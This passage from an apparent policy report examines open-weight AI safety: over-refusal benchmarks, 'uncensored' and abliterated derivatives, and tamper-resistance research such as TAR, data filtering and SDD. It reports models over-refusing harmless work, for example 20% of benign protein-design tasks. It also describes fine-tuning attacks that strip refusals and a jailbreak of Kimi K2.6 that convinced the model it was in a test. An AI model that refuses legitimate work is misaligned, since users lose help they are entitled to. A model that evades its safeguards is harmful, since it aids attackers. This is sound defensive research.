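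But a trademark mainly prevents confusion about who made a product. The General Court's suggestion made sense for phones because a buyer might never connect a device without the Android name to Google. A journalist can still write that an "uncensored" GLM-5.3 was built on Z.AI's model, even if it is released under another name, because trademark law generally lets people say truthfully what a product is made from. A reserved name would help a base developer deny that it approved a derivative, but not that it supplied most of the model.

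Google's third advantage was the advertising revenue it earns when people search on phones that other companies built. That income let it pay phone makers to cooperate and gave it a reason to care how well their phones worked. Meta also has plenty of advertising income, but it earns little when someone else's app runs on Llama. NVIDIA does profit from derivatives, but no more from safe ones than from dangerous ones. A base developer that earns nothing from derivatives would have to fund their safety entirely from what it spends to protect its reputation.

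Google had an easier job in other ways. It dealt with a limited number of large companies that wanted to keep selling phones for years, while Hugging Face hosts millions of models from uploaders who may never return. Compatibility was also easier to test than refusals are, because an app either runs or it doesn't, while a model's refusals vary with the wording of the request. Somebody can also retrain the model the day after it passes a test.

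Google is the open-weight developer best placed to repeat its Android approach, because it publishes the Gemma models and still controls the Play Store. It could refuse to list apps that use a version of Gemma without its safety training, but it would do so under close scrutiny. The CMA noted that device makers can already license Google's AI assistant, Gemini, through the same agreement as the Play Store, and that Samsung receives money for promoting Gemini. The campaign group Open Markets Institute has since welcomed a Commission decision that forces Google to open Android to rival AI services.

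### What competition law would allow

The rules Google was found to have broken apply only to dominant companies. Open-weight developers have many rivals offering similar models, so most could probably attach safety conditions to their services without breaking these rules. Their obstacle is practical, because a fine-tuner who dislikes the conditions can download another model.

A dominant developer would have to be more careful about the restrictions it imposes, but it could still impose some. Google warned that losing the case would leave dominant companies to choose between fully open and fully closed software. Kokott (2025), who advised the Court of Justice in *Google and Alphabet v Commission* before its ruling, disagreed. She wrote that such a company could still run a "managed open-source model" if its restrictions were proportionate and justified, and gave as an example Google's compatibility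 rules for phones that come with Google's apps.

By analogy, a dominant developer could probably require every derivative on its own hosting service to pass a safety test. Its legal position would be much weaker if it refused to host a company's medical chatbot because the company also sold a separate product elsewhere, built on a model without safeguards. Like the anti-fragmentation agreements, that condition would restrict products that don't use the developer's service.

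The developer could argue that the wider condition was necessary for safety. It would need evidence that stripped models cause serious harm, that its rule reduces the harm, and that a milder measure would not. It would have a better case than Google had on the last point, because reserving the Android name may protect a customer from buying the wrong phone, but a label on an image model does not protect a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic picture. No court has ruled on this argument in a case about open weights, and a judge might well say that legislators should decide which models are too dangerous to sell.

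Lawyers at Skadden also expect the 2026 judgment to make abuse in digital markets easier to prove (Batchelor, Terra and Leshev, 2026, *Google Android, the Final Chapter*). They point out that the judges also considered agreements that were lawful on their own when assessing the effect of the unlawful ones. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face, regulators could examine its rules for the site alongside its terms for selling chips.

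## User demand for models that refuse less

Safety training can drive away some of a developer's users, which is the lost demand in the payoff condition. The size of the loss depends on how often models refuse harmless requests and on whether the people who object leave or modify the model instead.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it may decline to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, because it reacts to the word "kill".

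*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, with 25 for each of ten types of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", and others mention violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. The researchers also changed a few words in the safe questions to make 200 unsafe ones, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They read every answer themselves and recorded whether the model complied, refused or partly refused.

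Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 prompts. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then kept those that at least two of three other models judged safe. One prompt asks for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered. They also compiled a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused.

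A model's refusal rate on the hard set is a poor guide to everyday use, since Cui and colleagues chose those prompts because models refused them. They also estimate that nearly 2% of the prompts they kept could be harmful after all. *ORFuzz* (2025) found that the standard sets matched human judgement poorly.

### The complaints about Llama 2

Users who complained that Llama 2's chat version refused too much had good reason. Röttger and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of their safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in harmless contexts, including one about killing someone in the game Call of Duty. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe questions.

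Much of this strictness came from the system prompt, a set of instructions that Meta supplied to go before each conversation. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%, although the model still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Meta dropped the prompt after criticism that included an early version of this research.

By contrast, the small chat model from the French developer Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. When the researchers shared those answers, Mistral added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and offered a cautious system prompt as an alternative. With that prompt, the model fully refused 9.6% of the safe questions.

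Meta's later models refused far less. On OR-Bench's hard set, Cui and colleagues measured refusal rates of 96.0% for the largest Llama 2 chat model, 37.7% for Llama 3 70B and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. They attribute some of this drop to the newer models also answering more of the harmful requests. Across the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings.

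Developers began to advertise lower rates of false refusal. Cui and colleagues confirmed Meta's claim for Llama 3. Anthropic made a similar claim for its Claude 3 models, but the study found that they still refused far more than most rivals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then cut the rate by more than half.

### Refusal rates in 2026

The original test, XSTest, has become easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several sets of prompts in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of a newer set called FalseReject. On OR-Bench's hard set, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts, and Anthropic's separate filters blocked another 17.4%. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would not face filters like these unless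 they installed them.

Models rarely refuse ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four closed models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash answered them all.

Biologists have more reason to complain. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, which differed mainly in whether the protein came from a harmless human source, a dangerous microbe, or a toxin or tightly controlled germ. The 19 models they tested in May 2026 refused 20.0% of the harmless versions. If a model refuses one step in an automated series, the scientist loses the whole run.

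Among the open-weight models in that test, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused 0.6% of all the prompts, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%, so Kimi must have refused most of the harmless ones. Llama and DeepSeek showed little judgement about what to refuse. When Weidener and colleagues made 75 attempts to get each model to answer plainly dangerous requests, those two refused only once each.

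Kimi K2.6 was strict, but CBS News reported that the security firm Mindgard got around the model's safeguards within a week, after which it produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons.

A model can be better both at refusing dangerous prompts and at answering harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by the share of prompts it refused in the most dangerous class, minus the share of harmless prompts it refused. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of 1, although six models refused more often overall. Companies whose customers work near sensitive subjects have reason to want a model that refuses selectively.

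### The argument for "uncensored" models

Some early fine-tuners objected to the base developer deciding what a model should refuse. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who made "uncensored" derivatives of Llama, gave their reasons in a blog post, *Uncensored Models*. He accepted that popular public chatbots should refuse to explain bomb-making, and pointed out that such refusals also protect the company running the service from political, legal and publicity trouble. But he thought that people running models on their own machines should set the limits themselves.

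Many open models of the time had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Hartford thought they had therefore absorbed American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and that every group deserved its own model. He complained that refusals interfered with writing evil characters in novels and with legal erotic role-play. He also appealed to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He argued that users needed to start with an unrestricted model before adding their own limits.

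The complaint about novels is the strongest, because realistic behavior by a fictional murderer harms nobody. The ownership argument ignores people other than the user, such as the women whose faces hobbyists, using their own computers, put on pornographic images. A reader commented that a fine-tuner who decided which answers were politically biased would only replace OpenAI's bias with their own.

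The last argument depends on somebody adding limits. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. The 25% is a rough figure because a language model classified the applications and nobody checked a sample by hand.

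Hartford told readers that they were responsible for what they did with a model's output, as they would be with a knife or a car. That blames the user and leaves out the fine-tuner and the base developer. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant, however, 404 Media criticised the firm in its headline and described his models as versions of Facebook's Llama. The investor's well-known name attracted attention, as it had with Civitai.

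The maker of a program for removing safeguards made a newer argument to NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News: a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. This is a serious reason to let people alter a model's political answers, but a much weaker reason to let everyone get help with weapons.

### Perplexity's altered DeepSeek R1

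Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained DeepSeek's open-weight R1 further to remove Chinese censorship, then published the weights and offered the new model on its own platform. R1 came close to the best reasoning models of early 2025 at much lower cost, but when users asked about subjects that China censors, it replied with messaging approved by the Communist Party, according to The Decoder.

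Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity wrote and marked the test itself, so the results are weaker support for its claim to have made the model unbiased than an outside assessment would be.

Perplexity got credit for correcting a fault that was blamed on DeepSeek, so it had good reason to name the base model, whereas Cursor had kept quiet about Kimi. DeepSeek also benefited, because it would have lost Perplexity as a user if R1 could not have been altered. eWeek quoted Perplexity's engineers as saying that they could not use R1 "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

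Removing R1's political refusals differs from removing ordinary safety training because those refusals protected a government, whereas safety training is supposed to protect potential victims. Both cases show that a fine-tuner who dislikes a model's refusals may change them instead of choosing another model.

### Counting safety-stripped derivatives

People have published many more models altered to refuse less since 2024. The number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News. By October, a CBS News search of the site for the term returned more than 8,000 results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covered a wider range of altered models, had already identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, with monthly additions rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

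Many of these are copies. When 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, about 30% of the results were unrelated to removing safeguards. Of the 12,360 that were related, 8,164 were existing altered models that had been compressed or converted to another format, and only 3,471 were original alterations. If the same share held among the 8,000 results in October, they would contain fewer than 2,500 distinct altered models.

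Many uncensored models may hardly be used. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models on the site accounted for 80% of all downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but the tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million, so the typical one probably had far fewer than the average.

The label also overstates how far some models have changed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), cited by 10a Labs, reports that these models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they still refused about a quarter. But searches of Hugging Face miss altered models whose labels don't reveal the change, as well as those kept private or distributed on other sites.

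Growth in uploads is poor evidence of growth in demand, because a person with a program that automates the alterations can publish dozens of models that nobody asked for. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original alterations a month until November 2025, when a new program automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

Applications built with these models are better evidence of demand, because they take effort to make. 10a Labs found that people were creating about 30 a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 by late 2025. The growth sped up several months before the new program appeared, so it was not simply a response to the extra supply. 10a Labs thinks it followed improvements that made the models easier for developers to install.

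### Users with good reasons

Some people, including the police and security researchers who simulate attacks, need a model that will discuss crime in detail. But WXXI News mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. A developer cannot tell these users apart once they have the weights.

The best-documented legitimate need for models that refuse less arose when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions from logs that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the guardrails of leading closed models blocked this material because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

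Hugging Face's team ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident, SC Media reported.

According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while Hugging Face's own work was blocked. The complaint is fair, but it does not support releasing modified models with their safeguards removed, because the model named in the disclosure is GLM 5.2 as Z.AI published it. A closed developer could also solve much of the problem by giving vetted security teams accounts with fewer restrictions.

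Z.AI, the base model's developer, got good publicity from the episode because its model did work that Anthropic's had refused. Fortune reported that the choice of a Chinese open-weight model had received even more attention than the attack itself.

### What strictness costs a base developer

People seem to alter whichever models are popular, and the counts of altered models don't suggest that refusals drive fine-tuners to more lenient bases. Among the altered Western models it could identify, 10a Labs found that 52% were based on Llama, 17% on Google's Gemma and 15% on Mistral's models. Mistral's models refused few harmless prompts and answered more harmful ones than most, yet people still altered them. The share of altered models with Chinese bases rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half by mid-2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide use.

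These counts leave out people who gave up on a strict model and went elsewhere. Developers' behaviour suggests such people exist. Meta dropped Llama 2's system prompt after complaints, and Weidener and colleagues report that leading companies now openly compete on false refusal rates.

Businesses are more likely to leave than hobbyists. A bank that wants a customer service chatbot would struggle to justify a model labelled "uncensored", and customers of a developer's hosted service cannot edit the weights at all. These are the paying customers, so the developer has a commercial reason to reduce false refusals in the version it publishes. Fewer false refusals are compatible with safety if the model still refuses dangerous requests, but Cui and colleagues' results suggest that many developers have reduced both kinds of refusal together.

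Hobbyists and small fine-tuners can alter an open-weight model and keep using it. Meta made this particularly easy with Llama 2 by publishing a plain version alongside the strict chat version. Others can then serve users who want fewer limits. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that paid a fine-tuner to make a less restricted version of a Mistral model. Volunteers then repackaged that version 73 times.

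Ordinary safety training therefore costs the base developer less when users can easily alter the model. In the earlier example with invented numbers, lost business made up $2 million of the $6 million total cost, and the developer had to expect more than 60% of the blame for the training to be worthwhile. If the people responsible for half of the lost business altered the model instead of leaving, the cost would fall to $5 million and the threshold to 50%. This assumes that the altered copies cause no scandals.

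The arrangement also lets a developer keep its reputation for caution while the people who modify its models meet the demand it refuses to meet. This lasts only as long as the public blames them, but a headline from the May 2026 press test named Meta and Google for models that others had altered.

A developer that made its safety measures hard to undo would lose this advantage. Users who now remove a few refusals from its language model could abandon it, as hobbyists abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0, if the refusals became permanent.

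## Safety training meant to survive modification

Researchers have spent several years trying to build protections that later training cannot easily undo, a property known as tamper resistance. They have made progress on limiting a model's dangerous scientific knowledge, but much less on making its refusals last.

### Why ordinary safety training is easily lost

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of tokens of text. Safety training comes later, is far shorter and leaves in place most of what the model would need to answer the requests it now refuses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research describing the effect of such training as a "wrapper" around the abilities that remain.

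Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the fine-tuner's own examples more likely, and nothing in that process rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. If a company fine-tunes a model on helpful answers to its customers, the model becomes more inclined to answer, and this probably carries over in part to requests it should decline.

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) state the argument mathematically. They treat a fine-tuned model as a blend of the original model and an ideal model for the new data, so harmful new data moves the blend away from safe behaviour. Their proof relies on a very simplified picture of a language model, but their experiments agree with it. The chat version of Llama 2 gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 0.3% of their test requests, and to 80% after they trained it further on 100 harmful examples.

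Harmless fine-tuning also weakens a model's safety training, though less than deliberate attempts to undo it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored how fully models complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. A safety-trained Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attempts to make it comply. These figures are pessimistic because the researchers looked for the training settings that did the most damage.

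### Refusing and not knowing

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous questions, or try to keep the information needed to answer them out of the model. The difference matters once somebody else has the weights. A model that refuses to discuss a nerve agent may still contain detailed information about it, and a fine-tuner only has to remove the refusals. If the model was never trained on the chemistry, the fine-tuner has to add it, which takes good training data.

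Some developers try to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. In one technique, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it processes dangerous subjects but otherwise stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues found that this protection wore off quickly when they trained the model further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. That text could not have taught the model the dangerous biology, so the model must have retained the knowledge.

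### Training against simulated modification

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make both refusals and unlearning last. In their method, TAR, the developer repeatedly imitates an attacker and adjusts the model so that the same attack would achieve less next time:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning.
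2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker might, for 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.
3. It measures how much of the safeguard has survived in the altered copy.
4. It changes the original weights in the direction that would have left the altered copy safer, while also training the original to keep its ordinary abilities.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, with different simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues did so for 750 rounds to protect against weapons knowledge. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights, θ, that minimise:

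λ₁ × average over attacks of S(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The penalty S is large when the attacked copy has become dangerous, and the penalty R is large when the original model has lost ordinary ability. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The objective has two levels because the attacker changes θ for its own purposes, and the developer chooses θ with those changes in mind.

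Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would mean tracing its influence through all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate this by working out how the attacked copy should change and applying that change to the original.

An obvious choice for S rewards the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, but a model trained this way learned to sabotage the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, the attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

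They tested the method on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on expert subjects close to weapons work. The questions do not ask for dangerous knowledge itself. Guessing would score 25%. They attacked each protected model in at least 24 ways, with each attack running for 500 steps by default, and averaged the results.

| Subject | Weapons-related score, original model | Same score after attacks, best rival method | Same score after attacks, TAR | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR |
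|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, the TAR models scored close to random guessing in chemistry and cybersecurity, but their general knowledge scores had fallen by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Protection also varied when an attack differed from the ones simulated in training, so a developer using TAR has to anticipate what attackers will do.

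TAR protected refusals much less well. In its developers' own tests, attempts to get harmful answers after further training succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Their team came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, which had released GPT-J without safeguards four years earlier. They focused on knowledge related to biological weapons, again using harmless expert questions as a stand-in.

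The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list and lets it through if it contains fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small language model then sorts the rest, separating documents on the dangerous subjects from those that merely share some vocabulary. This second stage used 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

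The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. The discarded documents included plenty of harmless science, though, so filtering may have caused smaller losses that these tests missed.

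The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore any of the knowledge.

Ten thousand training steps are not much of an obstacle, since they took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material would be harder to get. The harmless data and test questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material would take rarer expertise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much material an attacker would need.

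Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, so a filtered model with a search tool might make up for some of what it never learned. The model may not add much, though, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage until the researchers trained them further.

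The team also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The team suspects the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

These were small models, well behind others of their size, and nobody knows whether larger ones learn more from the few documents that slip through and so need stricter filtering. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The press credited OpenAI with removing dangerous material from those models' training data, but a company can get that credit even if its filter doesn't work.

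### Models that get worse when someone tampers with them

Chen and colleagues accept that a fine-tuner can make a model stop refusing, and instead try to make the resulting model useless.

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) uses about 8,000 training examples that pair a harmful request with a good answer to something else. For instance, a request for help bullying a child online gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A program checks that each answer is unrelated to the request.

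Anyone who later trains the model to comply with harmful requests teaches it to prefer harmful answers to the ones it would have given before. Because those earlier answers were well written and informative, the training should also make the model less likely to write good answers to any request.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 2's chat version, SDD had almost no effect on general knowledge, and harmless fine-tuning did no damage. Malicious fine-tuning cut the general knowledge score from 47.0% to 29.3%, on a test where guessing earns 25%. None of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst grade, even after training on 100 harmful examples, although the researchers note that milder harmful answers were still possible.

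The method's drawback is strange behaviour. A user whose innocent question resembles a harmful one might receive instructions for making coffee, which is more confusing than a refusal. The researchers made a version that begins with a refusal but still goes on to give the irrelevant answer.

### What happened when other researchers tested the defences

Defences against harmful retraining have often proved weaker than their developers claimed. Casper and colleagues found in a review of the field that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defences held for only several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the finding.

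Hossain and colleagues describe the original claims as thousands of steps, but a step usually uses several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it appears. The gap still matters, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

TamperBench attempts to test defences under the same conditions. Hossain and colleagues modified 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, in nine ways, some harmless and some malicious. For each combination of model and modification, they tried up to 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. They set that limit because a model too damaged to reason is unlikely to help anyone do harm.

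Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one modification, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without it. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the general ability test, against 0.45 for the undefended model. It lost some of those points by ignoring the required answer format and the rest by getting answers wrong. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

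They also applied SDD. On two of the three models, the average harmfulness after malicious training was within 0.04 of the score without the defense. Chen and colleagues had worked mainly with Llama 2, an older model, and had tried far fewer kinds of attack.

The benchmark results are more encouraging for careless fine-tuning. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and adjusted a defence called Booster to suit it, the harmfulness score of one Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence did little against the full attack. A developer might therefore be able to protect its model from a customer's mistakes but not from somebody determined to remove its refusals.

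TamperBench covers only defences that make models refuse, so it doesn't test filtering or TAR's stronger results on weapons knowledge. The 10,000-step figure for filtering comes from the people who built the filtered models, and they say a better attack could probably recover more. The field's record is a good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on the figure.

### Which harms each defence suits

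O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering training data might work for weapons knowledge but fail elsewhere. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A tendency, such as being abusive or willing to help with anything, does not depend on particular facts. Two other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of their training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Those teams suspected that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

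Filtering is therefore well suited to preventing the most alarming answers in the Financial Times test, such as those about poisons. If Meta had kept the relevant chemistry out of Llama 3.3's training data, the newspaper's altered copy might still have answered, but with little useful information.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate what each side needs. A version of GLM 5.2 with no knowledge of attacks would have been little use to Hugging Face's security team in analysing the July break-in.

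The Chai chatbot needed no dangerous knowledge to encourage a despairing man's suicidal thoughts. It drew on affection, jealousy and religious feeling, which are common in the novels its makers trained it on, and filtering these out would have ruined its ability to write fiction. A lasting habit of steering suicidal users towards help would have been the useful protection. Chai was trying to make its chatbot engaging, not to remove safeguards, so a defence that survives careless fine-tuning might have preserved some of that habit. No published test has examined this.

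ChatBIT offers nothing to filter either, because summarising public information draws on the same reading and writing skills as any office task.

Sexual images fall somewhere between weapons knowledge and emotional manipulation in how well data filtering works. Filtering out nudity would probably deter casual abusers of an image model, as it might have done with the first Stable Diffusion. But O'Brien and colleagues' approach depends on a shortage of good material for teaching a model what was filtered out, and pornography is plentiful. So are photographs of ordinary people's faces, which no developer could sensibly remove.

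### What a developer can buy today

Filtering for a narrow scientific danger is the best-supported purchase. Its computing cost was under 1% in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, and the share could be smaller for a larger model, because reading a document costs the same whatever size of model later trains on it. The developer also pays in other ways:

- It has to decide before pretraining, so it cannot protect a model it has already released.
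- If the filter proves faulty, it may have to train the model again from the beginning.
- Legitimate users lose the knowledge too, including biologists who already complain that models refuse them. No change of prompt or further approval from the developer would bring it back.

No available method makes refusals withstand a determined fine-tuner without reducing the model's general ability more than a commercial developer would accept. TAR cut a Llama 3 model's score on a general ability test by more than half and still left the model easy to misuse. Milder defences against accidental damage reduce ability less, but they still reduce it. With the settings TamperBench found for Booster, the same model's score fell by about 0.08 from 0.45.

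Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting a model's weights so that it runs, or accepts changes, only after an authorised decryption step. This would give the developer some of the control that a closed developer has. Nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model, and Casper and colleagues note that existing ways of computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any useful chatbot. People could not freely run or alter a locked model, so it would hardly count as open-weight.

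A developer can also test how its model behaves after malicious fine-tuning before it publishes the weights. The results can lead the company to withhold the weights, which is the only certain way to stop others from altering the model, though testing does not itself make the model safer. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test.

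## Whether divided blame weakens spending on durable safety

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how harmful a malicious user could make the model by fine-tuning it. Few developers have done this, and there are at least four possible explanations. Developers may underspend because other parties share the blame. Blame may fall on whoever is best known, which would give well-known developers a reason to be careful or to stop publishing weights. Law, release policies and national security may matter more than reputation. Or a developer's motives may make little difference, because the safeguards it could pay for do not last.

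### OpenAI's worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI write that developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Because a determined attacker would alter the model first, the researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could.

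OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used the company's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that achieve a goal. When they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, it almost entirely stopped refusing them and kept its general abilities.

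They then trained it for two kinds of harm. For biology, they let it search the web and practise on expert material, including laboratory procedures with errors for it to find. For hacking, they gave it 264 practice challenges. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. The hacking practice barely helped the altered model, which scored below o3 at hacking. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

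OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It had judged o3 below that level. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

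OpenAI was evaluating its own model and wanted to release it, although outside experts advised it on the method. The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. They warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly better than the last.

Open-weight models have since improved quickly. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulation had no active defenders and differed from OpenAI's, but a developer still could not safely reuse OpenAI's 2025 conclusion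 for a model released today.

The study did nothing to make gpt-oss harder to alter. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The study's main finding was that an altered version would probably be tolerable. This was sensible to check, and it gives OpenAI a good answer if critics later blame it for a derivative. A developer's reputation may benefit as much from visible checks like this as from lasting safeguards.

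### What other developers did

The Financial Times test drew more general claims that Google and Meta assess their open models before release. Meta does so under a policy called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, The Irish Times reported, citing a person close to the company. Neither account establishes whether the company tries to alter a model maliciously before publishing it.

Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight release apart from gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test. They therefore knew of none from Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, although a developer may test its models without publishing the results.

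Mistral labelled its early chat model as unmoderated only after outside researchers reported its unsafe answers. DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost none of the dangerous requests in the protein-design test. Z.AI, by contrast, gave access to GLM-5.3 in stages.

Outsiders have reported problems with the safeguards on two Moonshot models. Mindgard got around Kimi K2.6's safeguards, partly by convincing the model that it was in a test environment. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had heard nothing back, and Moonshot did not answer CBS News either. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot released K3's weights by 27 July, as planned.

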